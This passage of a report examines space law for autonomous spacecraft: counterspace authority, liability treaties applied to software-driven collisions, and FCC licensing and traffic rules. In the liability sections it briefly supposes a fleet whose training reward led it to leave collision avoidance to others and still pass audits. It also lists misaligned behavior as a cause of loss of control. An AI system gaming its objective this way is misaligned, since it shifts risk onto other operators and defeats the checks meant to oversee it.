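CSIS bases authority on whether an action can be undone. It suggests that lower-level commanders could be authorized to jam satellites, while a more senior commander would keep the decision to destroy them. This is a sensible default, because an officer can end a mistaken jamming but can't undo a satellite's destruction. However, the rule needs exceptions. Jamming an early-warning satellite for five minutes is reversible, but its owner might conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. Jamming a satellite that relies on ground commands could also keep it from avoiding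 debris and lead to a collision, which can't be undone.

A person can approve a destructive response in time only if there are a few minutes to respond. If a missile needs three minutes to reach a low orbit, approval may well come too late. But destroying another satellite would not stop that missile, so the defender's useful options are to move the targeted satellite, deceive the missile's sensors or intercept the missile.

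Agreed separation zones would give commanders more time. As an example of reducing such risks, CSIS cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made in the 1970s to keep encounters between their ships from escalating. In orbit, a separation of 10 km would give commanders 3.7 minutes against the accelerating craft in the table, and 100 km would give them 12 minutes. The time grows with the square root of the distance, so doubling the time requires four times the distance.

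A zone could not exclude everything. Approaches within 1 km happen in LEO every minute or so, nearly all of them between objects that are just passing. Speed distinguishes these from visits. An object crossing at 10 km/s passes through a zone 100 km wide in ten seconds, while one moving at Cosmos 2612's average speed would take about 20 hours. States could agree that a craft needs permission, or must at least give notice, before it stays within the zone for more than an hour. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of space as territory, so such a rule would have to be a mutual promise. It would bind only the states that joined, and it would be hardest to apply in GEO, where satellites of different countries are often close together.

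Bans on destructive tests have progressed further. In 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on states not to conduct destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground. The United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and others have promised not to conduct them. O'Meara thinks a comprehensive ban that includes China and Russia is unlikely for now. Those two countries have instead proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which no state has adopted. The treaty would not ban tests of the ground-launched missiles that have produced most of the debris from anti-satellite weapons.

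A test ban is much easier to verify than a ban on weapons in orbit would be, because trackers around the world can see the fragments from a test, while a jammer can look like any other communications satellite. But the pledges cover only tests, not use in war, and a state that has never tested a weapon on a satellite may still be willing to fire one.

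## Liability under the space treaties

When one spacecraft accidentally damages another, the dispute is usually about compensation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972 govern such disputes (United Nations, 2002). Governments negotiated both treaties when states ran nearly all spacecraft and people on the ground made the decisions.

### Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty

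Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It must authorize those companies' activities and keep them under "continuing supervision", a phrase the treaty does not define.

Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage caused by a space object if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for the launch. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damages* notes that this article does not explicitly require fault and that its connection to Article VI is unclear. *Whose Fault Is It?* (2020) reports the view of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that responsibility arises from an unlawful act, while liability can follow from a lawful one.

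Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit, and the object's ownership does not change. Martin and Freeland also apply this to spacecraft that carry artificial intelligence.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to act with "due regard" for the interests of other states. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause harmful interference must consult first, and a state that fears such interference may request consultation. A government about to allow an autonomous fleet into an altitude where other satellites already operate would have good reason to consult, but the treaty does not require the states involved to reach an agreement.

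### What the Liability Convention adds

The launching state has absolute liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so it must pay even if nobody was careless. It is exempt only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence. For damage in space, a launching state must pay only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. These rules apply to three routes to loss of control as follows.

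| Cause | Damage on the ground | Damage in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The launching state pays | It pays if careless design, testing or operation caused the damage |
| Hijacking by an outsider | The launching state pays | It pays if careless security let the hijacker in |
| Misaligned behavior | The launching state pays | It pays if somebody carelessly chose or tested the objective |

States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable. The victim can demand full compensation from any of them, and the state that pays can then recover shares from the others.

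"Damage" means death, injury, or lost or damaged property. The definition does not mention the fuel that other operators spend on avoiding debris. Mejia-Kaiser (2009), in *Collision Course*, concludes that creating debris does not lead to liability until the debris damages a working spacecraft.

### A satellite that dodges into another

Suppose a manufacturer in state A builds a satellite, a rocket launches it from state B, and a company in state C orders the launch and operates the satellite. The onboard software detects a danger from debris and fires the thrusters without human approval. The maneuver sends the satellite into a working satellite owned by a company in state D, and the collision destroys both.

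| State | Connection | Launching state? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its manufacturer built the satellite | No, unless A also took part in the launch or procured it |
| B | The rocket left from its territory | Yes |
| C | Its company ordered the launch | Probably |

It is uncertain whether C is a launching state, because the convention refers to a *state* that procures a launch and here a company procured it. The best argument for including C is that Article VI treats the company's activity as C's own. The same doubt arose over Iridium 33, which a Russian rocket had launched from Kazakhstan for an American company. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Iridium-Cosmos Collision Fact Sheet* (2012), it was unclear which of the three countries was the launching state, and nobody had registered the satellite with the United Nations. If C's company had bought the satellite after it reached orbit,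 C might not be a launching state, although it would still have to supervise the company.

The lawyer Alex Li (2025) recounts in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that the drafters of the Liability Convention deliberately set no standard of care for fault, because they thought accidents unlikely and did not want to delay the convention. Mejia-Kaiser suggests asking whether the operator knew or could have known of the danger, and whether it could reasonably have done something about it.

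Because software chose the burn, D would look for carelessness before the burn. If C's company had let the satellite move without checking the new path against the catalog, the fault would be fairly plain. If the software did check and found a collision risk of 1 in 10 million, there was probably no fault, and D's company would bear its own loss. Over a million burns, a large fleet is quite likely to have a collision like this, even if every decision was reasonable.

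To prove its claim, D must show that it suffered damage, that the other object belonged to a particular launching state, that somebody was at fault, and that this fault caused the collision. Tracking data would easily establish the first two points, since both satellites were in the catalog. Causation could be harder to prove. If D's satellite had made an unannounced burn an hour earlier, even a perfect check might have missed the danger, and C could argue that skipping the check made no difference.

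C's company also holds the best evidence, its decision logs. Mejia-Kaiser cites the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice allowed a victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the place where the harm occurred. Such evidence carries special weight when linked facts lead logically to a single conclusion. In Kratos' *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, the space lawyer Jesús Bernal Allende would go further and, if logs are missing or corrupted, presume every decision from that period invalid until somebody proves otherwise.

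Only a state can claim under the convention, so D would claim on its company's behalf, through diplomatic channels and normally within a year. It could seek compensation from B or C. B might object that it only hosted the launch and is not responsible for a company in C. Article V supports D, because it makes joint launchers liable for "any damage caused", but B could rely on Article III, which requires fault by the state or by people for whom it is responsible.

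If talks fail for a year, either state can demand a three-member Claims Commission. If every step takes the full time allowed, an award could come three and a half years after the collision. The award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it.

D's company could sue in C's courts instead, but D could not then pursue a treaty claim for the same damage. If the destroyed satellite had belonged to another company in C, C would not be liable under the convention, which excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals. An American company whose satellite was destroyed by a Starlink satellite would therefore have to rely on ordinary courts or insurance rather than a treaty claim against the United States. Li points out that the more launching states a mission has, the more likely the victim's own state is to be one of them.

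### A fragment years later

Twelve years later, a fragment from the collision hits a satellite that belongs to state E. In principle, E has a strong claim. When a collision between two states' objects damages a third state's spacecraft, Article IV makes both states liable for the whole loss if either was at fault. They divide the compensation according to their fault, or equally if their shares of the fault can't be established. The usual one-year limit for claims runs from the new damage, or from when E identifies the liable state. Mejia-Kaiser adds that launching states are responsible for fragments just as they are for the original object. States also tend to outlast companies, which helps claimants when debris stays in orbit for a century.

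E's evidence is much weaker than D's was. If the fragment is larger than about 10 cm, trackers may have linked it to the first collision years before. Nobody tracks most pieces between 1 and 10 cm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first collision produced 20% of the pieces of this size at E's altitude. Without other evidence, the chance that one of them hit E's satellite is also 20%. Suppose the jolt to the satellite shows a direction of impact five times as likely for a fragment from that collision as for other debris. The chance rises to

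(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8) ≈ 56%.

E must also prove fault in the original collision. If the surviving records make fault 60% likely and the two points are independent, the chance that both are true is only about a third.

Each further collision adds another link to the chain. The fragment may have come from an old rocket stage that debris from the first collision had broken up. If three links are each 60% likely, the whole chain is 22% likely. The chain also includes other people's decisions, since the owner of the rocket stage left it in orbit and E chose to fly where debris was dense. Kerr's *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)* examines how fault applies to such a cascade, including whether it matters that an operator ignored international best practice.

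Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, call fault-based liability in space "nearly inoperative" because investigators often cannot tell which object caused the damage. That is probably too strong for a collision between two cataloged satellites, but it describes E's position well. An operator deciding whether to take a risk has little reason to fear claims from the later collisions in a cascade, though these may cause most of the harm.

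### Cosmos 954 and the collision of 2009

The best-known claim under the convention concerned damage on the ground. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces Canada's statement of claim. Searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were lethally so.

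Canada could easily prove where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted at a UN meeting and in a diplomatic note that the debris was Soviet. The search and cleanup cost about C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6.04 million. According to *After the Fall*, Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment in any case.

In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million, about half the claim. The protocol contains no admission of liability and does not mention the convention (Government of Canada, 1981). The case shows that a state can obtain payment without a claims commission, but it is a poor guide to orbital collisions because it involved one satellite with a known owner and Canada did not have to prove fault. The convention would have worked the same way if software had steered Cosmos 954 into the atmosphere.

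No state pursued a claim after Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*. Neither side had enough evidence to prove fault, according to The Space Review. Russia also had little to claim for. Cosmos 2251 had apparently been out of control for more than thirteen years (von der Dunk 2009), and Mejia-Kaiser considers it worthless debris.

The United States could have argued that Russia was careless to leave a dead satellite in a busy orbit. Russia could have replied that only Iridium 33 could change its orbit. Mejia-Kaiser suggests that a state can be at fault if it knew of a danger, even if its company did not, which would make the US military's tracking data important. She cites a report that those data showed a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision. Shepperd later reconstructed the events and found practically no risk in the military's data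 until after Iridium 33's last burns. A commission would have had to choose between these findings before deciding what the United States knew.

### Whether autonomy leaves a legal gap

Bernal Allende argues that responsibility attaches to the activity and the space object, whether a person or an algorithm ordered the burn. When no person gave the order, he would look for fault in design, deployment and supervision, asking what engineers optimized the software to do and whether the operator could have foreseen the result.

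This works well for several of the cases in earlier sections. DART's engineers changed a setting shortly before launch without testing it properly, and a commission could judge that decision without asking what the spacecraft "intended". It could also find fault in the training reward that led the hypothetical fleet to leave collision avoidance to others, even though no single maneuver broke a rule.

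Li thinks the law needs more revision. He argues that human error may become irrelevant as a basis for fault if software makes its own decisions. Decisions that software has learned to make can be hard to decipher, and if one program analyzes the data and another acts on it, investigators may not know which one went wrong. *Space AI* (2025) also describes it as unclear how Articles VI and VII apply when an unexpected decision by onboard AI contributes to an accident.

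Others doubt that states can still supervise autonomous spacecraft. *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation* finds that reduced human control fits poorly with the duty of continuing supervision. Bernal Allende agrees, because thousands of satellites can make decisions faster than anyone can review them.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not require an official to approve each burn, so the worry about supervising autonomous spacecraft seems overstated. A government can set limits, inspect samples of the logs and make sure that the company can stop its software. Starlink makes too many avoidance maneuvers for a regulator to approve each one, but the regulator could still audit them.

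The worry about fault is more serious when two fleets interact. Bernal Allende expects cases in which each system works as designed, but together they produce an outcome that nobody planned for. If nobody was careless, the launching states can still be identified under the treaties, but none of them has to pay. The same gap already exists when a burn under human control causes damage by bad luck, though autonomy could make such cases more common.

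Li would also relax absolute liability for damage on the ground for states that have properly certified their software, but only once widely accepted certification standards exist. He argues that these states have less control over AI decisions and that victims now have better access to information. Neither argument is very persuasive, because operators still hold most of the evidence about what their software did, and victims on the ground have no control over the satellite.

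### Proposed remedies

Changing the convention would be slow, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. *Navigating AI-lien Terrain* (2024) therefore proposes both clarifying the law and building regulation from the bottom up. Some countries already pass the cost of compensation on to operators. *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige, 2026) reports that a bill Estonia's cabinet backed in November 2026 would let the state recover a whole compensation payment from a company, even if the company was not at fault.

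**Strict liability in orbit.** If launching states had to pay without proof of fault, D would be compensated even for an unlucky burn. But people on the ground are bystanders, whereas both operators in a satellite collision helped create the risk. If a $1 million satellite and a $300 million satellite destroyed each other, the cheaper satellite's launching state would owe $300 million and the other state would owe $1 million, whichever operator made the mistake. The treaty would still need a fault rule to correct that. Strict liability also wouldn't help E, which cannot show whose fragment hit its satellite.

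Bernal Allende proposes a guarantee fund that would compensate victims before anyone assigns blame. It could also help E if it covered damage by unidentified debris. If one $100 million satellite were lost each year, the cost spread over the 17,247 working satellites would be about $5,800 each per year. A flat fee would not reward caution. A fairer charge would rise with each satellite's collision risk and the time its debris would stay in orbit.

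**A defined standard of care.** Li wants standards that become stricter as human control decreases. They would make fault easier to prove, because D could compare the company's conduct with a written rule. Choosing that rule would be difficult. If the standard required a maneuver only at the customary collision probability of 1 in 10,000, instead of Starlink's much lower threshold, an operator with poor tracking could comply without moving its satellite out of danger, because uncertainty about the objects' positions can lower the calculated probability. Duties to share planned maneuvers, keep logs and test software against other moving satellites would be easier to define and harder to evade.

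Li also proposes extending the term "launching state" to states and companies that control a satellite's AI. This could make A a launching state if its manufacturer kept control of the software, but D would still have to prove fault.

Bernal Allende told Kratos that operators should register and certify in advance which decisions their machines may make. Other operators could look up these limits, and any action outside them would create liability, even if it did some good. After an accident, auditors would ask whether the machine's decision was within the best range the design permitted, given the information available.

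This would make the behavior of other fleets easier to predict and would give D a simple way to prove fault if the software had exceeded its limits. But software can do harm within its limits. The certifier would have to examine the software's objective as well, because otherwise the fleet that leaves burns to others would pass the audit. Penalizing helpful actions outside the limits could also discourage designers from allowing an emergency dodge. Armed forces are unlikely to publish what their satellites are allowed to do, for the same reasons they keep their rules of engagement secret.

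### Why debris needs its owner's consent

No treaty obliges a state to remove its dead satellites and rocket stages, as Chen and colleagues point out. Under Article VIII, another state may not remove them without permission either. An object still belongs to its owner after it stops working, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction and control. Ownership covers component parts, so the rule also applies to fragments. Thousands of tracked objects have not been traced to a launch, so it is unclear whose permission is needed to remove them.

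Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty gives states little leverage over another state's debris. They can request talks about an activity that another state has planned, but a rocket stage that has drifted for forty years hardly counts as one. Removing the stage without permission could also look like an attack.

The requirement is sensible because a dead satellite may contain secret equipment, and its launching state could still face claims if a clumsy removal breaks it up. An owner might therefore refuse even free removal unless the remover accepts the risk. Such refusals leave large old rocket stages in orbit.

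Britain and New Zealand have tried to make consent easier. In October 2024 their space agencies signed a non-binding arrangement on servicing and debris removal, and the UK published a summary on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026), the arrangement divides a mission into five stages, from launch to disposal. During servicing, the states connected to the two spacecraft may split liability equally or agree not to claim against each other. New Zealand requires permit applicants to obtain the owner's consent, and they may also need an agreement with the state that registered the object.

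Such an arrangement settles only which of the participants pays. If a removal goes wrong and fragments hit another country's satellite, that country can still seek full compensation from any liable launching state, provided it can prove fault and show where the fragments came from.

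## Licenses and traffic rules for autonomous spacecraft

A license lets a government set conditions before launch, whereas liability rules apply after a collision. Licensing is also the main way states carry out their treaty duty to supervise private companies in space. In the United States, the FCC does much of this work through its radio licenses. It does not license satellites the Defense Department owns, but companies that serve the military need a license, according to Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026).

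### The conditions on Starlink

The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), which authorized SpaceX's 15,000 second-generation Starlink satellites in January, requires SpaceX to report every six months how many conjunctions it identified and how many led to a maneuver or to talks with another operator. SpaceX must also list the satellites it retired, those that reentered or lost the ability to maneuver, and any outages of the collision-avoidance system. A fault in a single satellite counts as an outage if it prevents the satellite from reducing a collision risk to the target level.

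Another condition limits failures in orbit. The FCC adds up the years that each failed satellite will remain in orbit, and if the total passes 100, SpaceX must stop launching until the FCC approves a new plan to reduce the failures or their risk. By Nicolls's estimates of how long dead satellites stay in orbit, fewer than 25 failures near 550 km would reach the limit, compared with about 400 near 480 km, where each satellite would stay up for three months. This gives SpaceX a reason to use low orbits, but the condition takes effect only after satellites have failed. If a bad update permanently disabled 1,000 satellites at 480 km, the FCC could halt further launches but could do nothing about the disabled satellites.

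None of the conditions covers the software that chooses the burns, so SpaceX does not have to test it against set scenarios, open it to inspectors or report changes to it. The order also does not set a collision-risk threshold for maneuvers. It mentions that Starlink satellites maneuver when the risk reaches 1 in a million, but by July SpaceX was using 3 in 10 million. SpaceX could probably raise the threshold again without a new license, although the choice affects every operator nearby.

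FCC rules treat a satellite that can maneuver effectively as having zero collision risk unless there is evidence to the contrary. Viasat, a competitor of SpaceX, had asked the FCC to consider the combined risk of the whole fleet, the risk left after each maneuver and the danger from debris too small to track. The FCC replied that it had addressed these points in earlier orders. It added that SpaceX had reported two disposal failures in the first year of the second generation, compared with six in the first year of reporting on the first generation, though it admitted that the comparison was imperfect. These counts show that the satellites rarely fail, but they don't measure how well the software avoids collisions. Zero is also clearly too low an estimate of collision risk for a fleet that makes hundreds of thousands of burns a year.

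### The FCC's new rules for all operators

On 22 July 2026 the FCC replaced its satellite rules entirely. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) leaves the start date to a later notice and keeps the conditions in existing licenses, including SpaceX's. Applicants will mostly certify that they meet set limits, and the FCC will presume that an application within those limits serves the public interest.

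The limits apply to each satellite separately. The last column of the table gives the expected result if every satellite in a fleet of 15,000 only just met them.

| Event | Limit per satellite | Expected number in a fleet of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an object over 10 cm | 1 in 1,000, counting the risk as zero while the satellite can maneuver | 15 |
| Hit by small debris that ends control and prevents disposal | 1 in 100 | 150 |
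| Failed disposal | 1 in 10 | 1,500 |
| Human casualty from falling parts | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |

Starlink does far better than this, and its cap of 100 failure-years is much stricter than a 10% disposal failure rate. But that cap is a condition of SpaceX's license, not a general limit. Amazon and the Canadian operator Telesat asked the FCC to remove it, while SpaceX has supported adding it to other companies' licenses.

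New rules will require operators in general to name a contact for collision avoidance, share their ephemerides with a tracking service, and take "all possible steps" to assess and reduce the risk when they receive a conjunction warning. Operators outside GEO must also file safety reports every six months. The FCC is still asking whether these reports should cover disposal failures and high-risk encounters. It encourages but does not require operators to share covariances and, in LEO, to update their forecasts every eight hours.

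The application form asks applicants to describe how a satellite maneuvers and how reliable the system is, but it doesn't ask for evidence that the software makes good decisions. Applicants must certify that they can order a satellite to stop transmitting immediately, but they don't have to certify that they can stop its thrusters. A satellite could therefore comply if it stopped transmitting but kept steering itself toward the wrong place.

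The FCC also rejected a proposal for regular reviews of whether operators keep to their certifications, because it thought they would burden companies and its own staff. Instead it can end a license, and an applicant with a history of "anomalous events" loses the presumption in its favor. An operator whose license ends must keep control of its satellites until they leave orbit, which it cannot do if it has already lost control of them.

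FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the new rules keep licensing focused on the agency's core duties, which he listed as spectrum, interference, national security and orbital debris. Software that steers satellites could fall under orbital debris, so the narrow focus alone does not explain why the FCC does not examine it.

### Servicing and mining missions

The new rules create a license category for spacecraft without a fixed orbit, such as servicing vehicles and lunar craft. A company that plans to approach another spacecraft must certify that that spacecraft's operator consents. It must also share updated forecasts and covariances before and during the approach, consult other federal agencies and disclose the risk of explosion, collision or released debris. The rules do not set a keep-out zone or require the independent collision-avoidance sensor that DART's investigators recommended.

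The FCC says it licenses the radio station on a spacecraft, not the spacecraft as a whole. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reentries. No American agency has a general license for what a servicing or mining craft does in space. When the FCC adopted its rules, the Aerospace Industries Association was still asking how they would fit with "any future" system of mission authorization at the Commerce Department. A 2015 law lets Americans own the resources they extract from an asteroid but did not create a license for mining. A company like AstroForge can therefore obtain its radio and launch licenses without any agency certifying its autonomous software.

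### European and United Nations rules

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025. The regulation would bind companies directly and set common rules on debris, collision avoidance and cybersecurity, including for foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. The proposal set 1 January 2030 as the start date, so no operator has to follow the rules in December 2026.

In 2019 the UN's space committee adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of outer space, which are already in use. Their recommendations to states and operators include exchanging contact details, sharing orbital data and checking for conjunctions throughout controlled flight. No treaty requires states to follow the guidelines, but a state can make them binding by writing them into its own law. The FCC's new requirements to name a contact and share forecasts overlap with some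 of the guidelines.

### Who has to move

At sea, an international convention requires a powered ship to give way to another crossing from its right. Orbit has no general right-of-way rule. Operators decide who moves case by case or by private agreement, as NASA and SpaceX did.

A right-of-way rule would be easy to write for an encounter between a working satellite and one without thrusters, but much harder for two satellites that can both maneuver. Always requiring the more agile satellite to yield would penalize operators for installing better thrusters, while making the newcomer yield would give the first company to fill an altitude a lasting advantage.

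Kepler, a satellite operator, told the FCC that its satellites, which often have no propulsion, will fall through a dense Starlink shell at 360 km. SpaceX promised to make the avoidance maneuvers unless the other operator preferred to do so, but it opposed a license condition that would have made it fully responsible. The FCC considered the promise sufficient. Its order requires SpaceX to keep the commitments it made as an applicant, so the promise may be enforceable, but it would not bind any other fleet at that altitude.

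The US Commerce Department's civil traffic service, TraCSS (Traffic Coordination System for Space), can warn operators about a conjunction and give them better data, but it cannot order a burn or assign responsibility for one. In August 2026 it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, plus accounts for ten national governments, according to Oktenli. That number of satellites is equal to about two-thirds of the working satellites in McDowell's count. Under the FCC's new rules, an operator will have to respond to a conjunction warning but will still decide for itself whether to move.

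Oktenli proposes that each alert include the age of the data, the model version and the source of the covariance, and that it clearly separate estimates from recommendations. He sees no need for a single worldwide threshold. Operators would use a common format to state who has accepted responsibility for moving, for what period and when that acceptance expires. This is less than a right-of-way rule, but it would help prevent two satellites from both moving or both waiting.

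### Limiting what the software may do

Oktenli's September 2026 proposal divides collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer estimates the objects' positions and the uncertainty in them. The decision layer compares the possible responses, including their drawbacks and the risk that would remain. The authority layer determines which maneuvers the software may start on its own and who can overrule it. Small, reversible corrections could be approved in advance. Larger maneuvers, or those near protected regions, would need stronger evidence, coordination with others or new approval from a person.

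The software's authority would also shrink as conditions worsen, for example when data are out of date, models give conflicting results or communication fails. Oktenli thinks a machine should not gain freedom merely because time is running out.

This becomes difficult when a warning comes late. Suppose a satellite receives a warning six hours before it is predicted to pass 200 m from a piece of debris. The satellite and debris have a combined radius of 10 m, as in earlier examples. The operator wants to lower the probability of collision (Pc) to 1 in a million. The table assumes that the whole shift from the burn adds to the miss distance.

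| | Fresh tracking data | Stale tracking data |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 100 m | 1 km |
| Pc without a burn | 7 in 10,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Burn needed | 0.3 cm/s | 4 cm/s |

With stale data the satellite needs a burn twelve times as large, because it has to move clear of a much wider region. Yet this is when Oktenli's proposal would restrict the software most. If the proposal allowed only small corrections, such as a burn of 0.3 cm/s, the software could barely change the risk. Doing nothing would leave a risk of 5 in 100,000, and new data might show that the real danger is greater.

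A person can still help if the satellite will soon be in contact with the ground. Waiting one hour raises the necessary burn only from 4 to about 5 cm/s, and the operator may get new tracking data in the meantime. Waiting four hours raises it to 12 cm/s.

Oktenli does leave room for the software to act without contact, by carrying out the safest response that people have already approved for poor data. In this example, that should be the 4 cm/s burn, followed by a new forecast for other operators. If the other object were a working satellite whose operator had accepted responsibility, the safest response would be to stay on course. Limiting the software's authority should therefore mean giving it fewer choices, not just reducing the size of the burn.

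The case for restraint is stronger if the data on all other objects are stale, as they might be after a long outage of Space-Track, because a burn would take the satellite off a path it had already checked and onto one it could not check. In the crowded shell at 550 km, a random path carries a collision risk of about 1 in 100,000 over six hours. That is less than the 5 in 100,000 from the debris, so the burn still makes sense. But it is more than thirty times the 3 in 10 million at which a Starlink normally moves, so a satellite that kept using that threshold during such an outage could increase its risk of collision.

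A regulator could turn these ideas into a certification test. The operator would replay past warnings with older data, missing covariances or conflicting sensor readings, and show what its software did in each case. The test would also need to cover the approved fallback, because unchecked settings in an emergency mode finally destroyed the Hitomi satellite.

### Cost, secrecy and uneven rules

Operators have objected to much milder duties than this. The FCC proposed that they update their contact details within 48 hours of a change, but kept the existing ten-day limit after companies pointed out that the two days could fall on a weekend. The company Manifest Space wanted satellites below 4,000 km to send forecasts every second, which the FCC thought some operators would find difficult. Spire asked the FCC to consider how the burden of safety reports varies with fleet size.

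NASA proposed that the reports also cover high-risk events and the quality of forecasts, but acknowledged that this would mean considerably more work. The FCC has not yet required these additions. This is the information outsiders would most need to judge avoidance software, and SpaceX itself has urged regulators to evaluate the quality of operators' forecasts. Exempting very small fleets would answer much of the objection about the extra work.

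Secrecy is a harder problem. CONFERS, an industry group for satellite servicing, asked for a way to share forecasts without exposing government clients. A servicing vehicle's path can reveal where a secret satellite is, and a published list of what the vehicle's software is allowed to do could help an attacker predict how it would respond. Operators could show these details to a regulator in confidence, but other operators would then have less information for planning their own maneuvers.

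SpaceX's main complaint is that the rules are uneven. It says it volunteered its reports, and the lack of similar ones from others could mislead the public about which systems are risky. It also objects to companies that obtain licenses abroad, sell services in the United States and claim that American rules do not bind them. The new FCC rules address part of this complaint by extending safety reporting to other operators and by requiring foreign systems with access to the American market to share forecasts. They cannot bind foreign operators that do no business in the United States, even if their satellites fly close to Starlinks.
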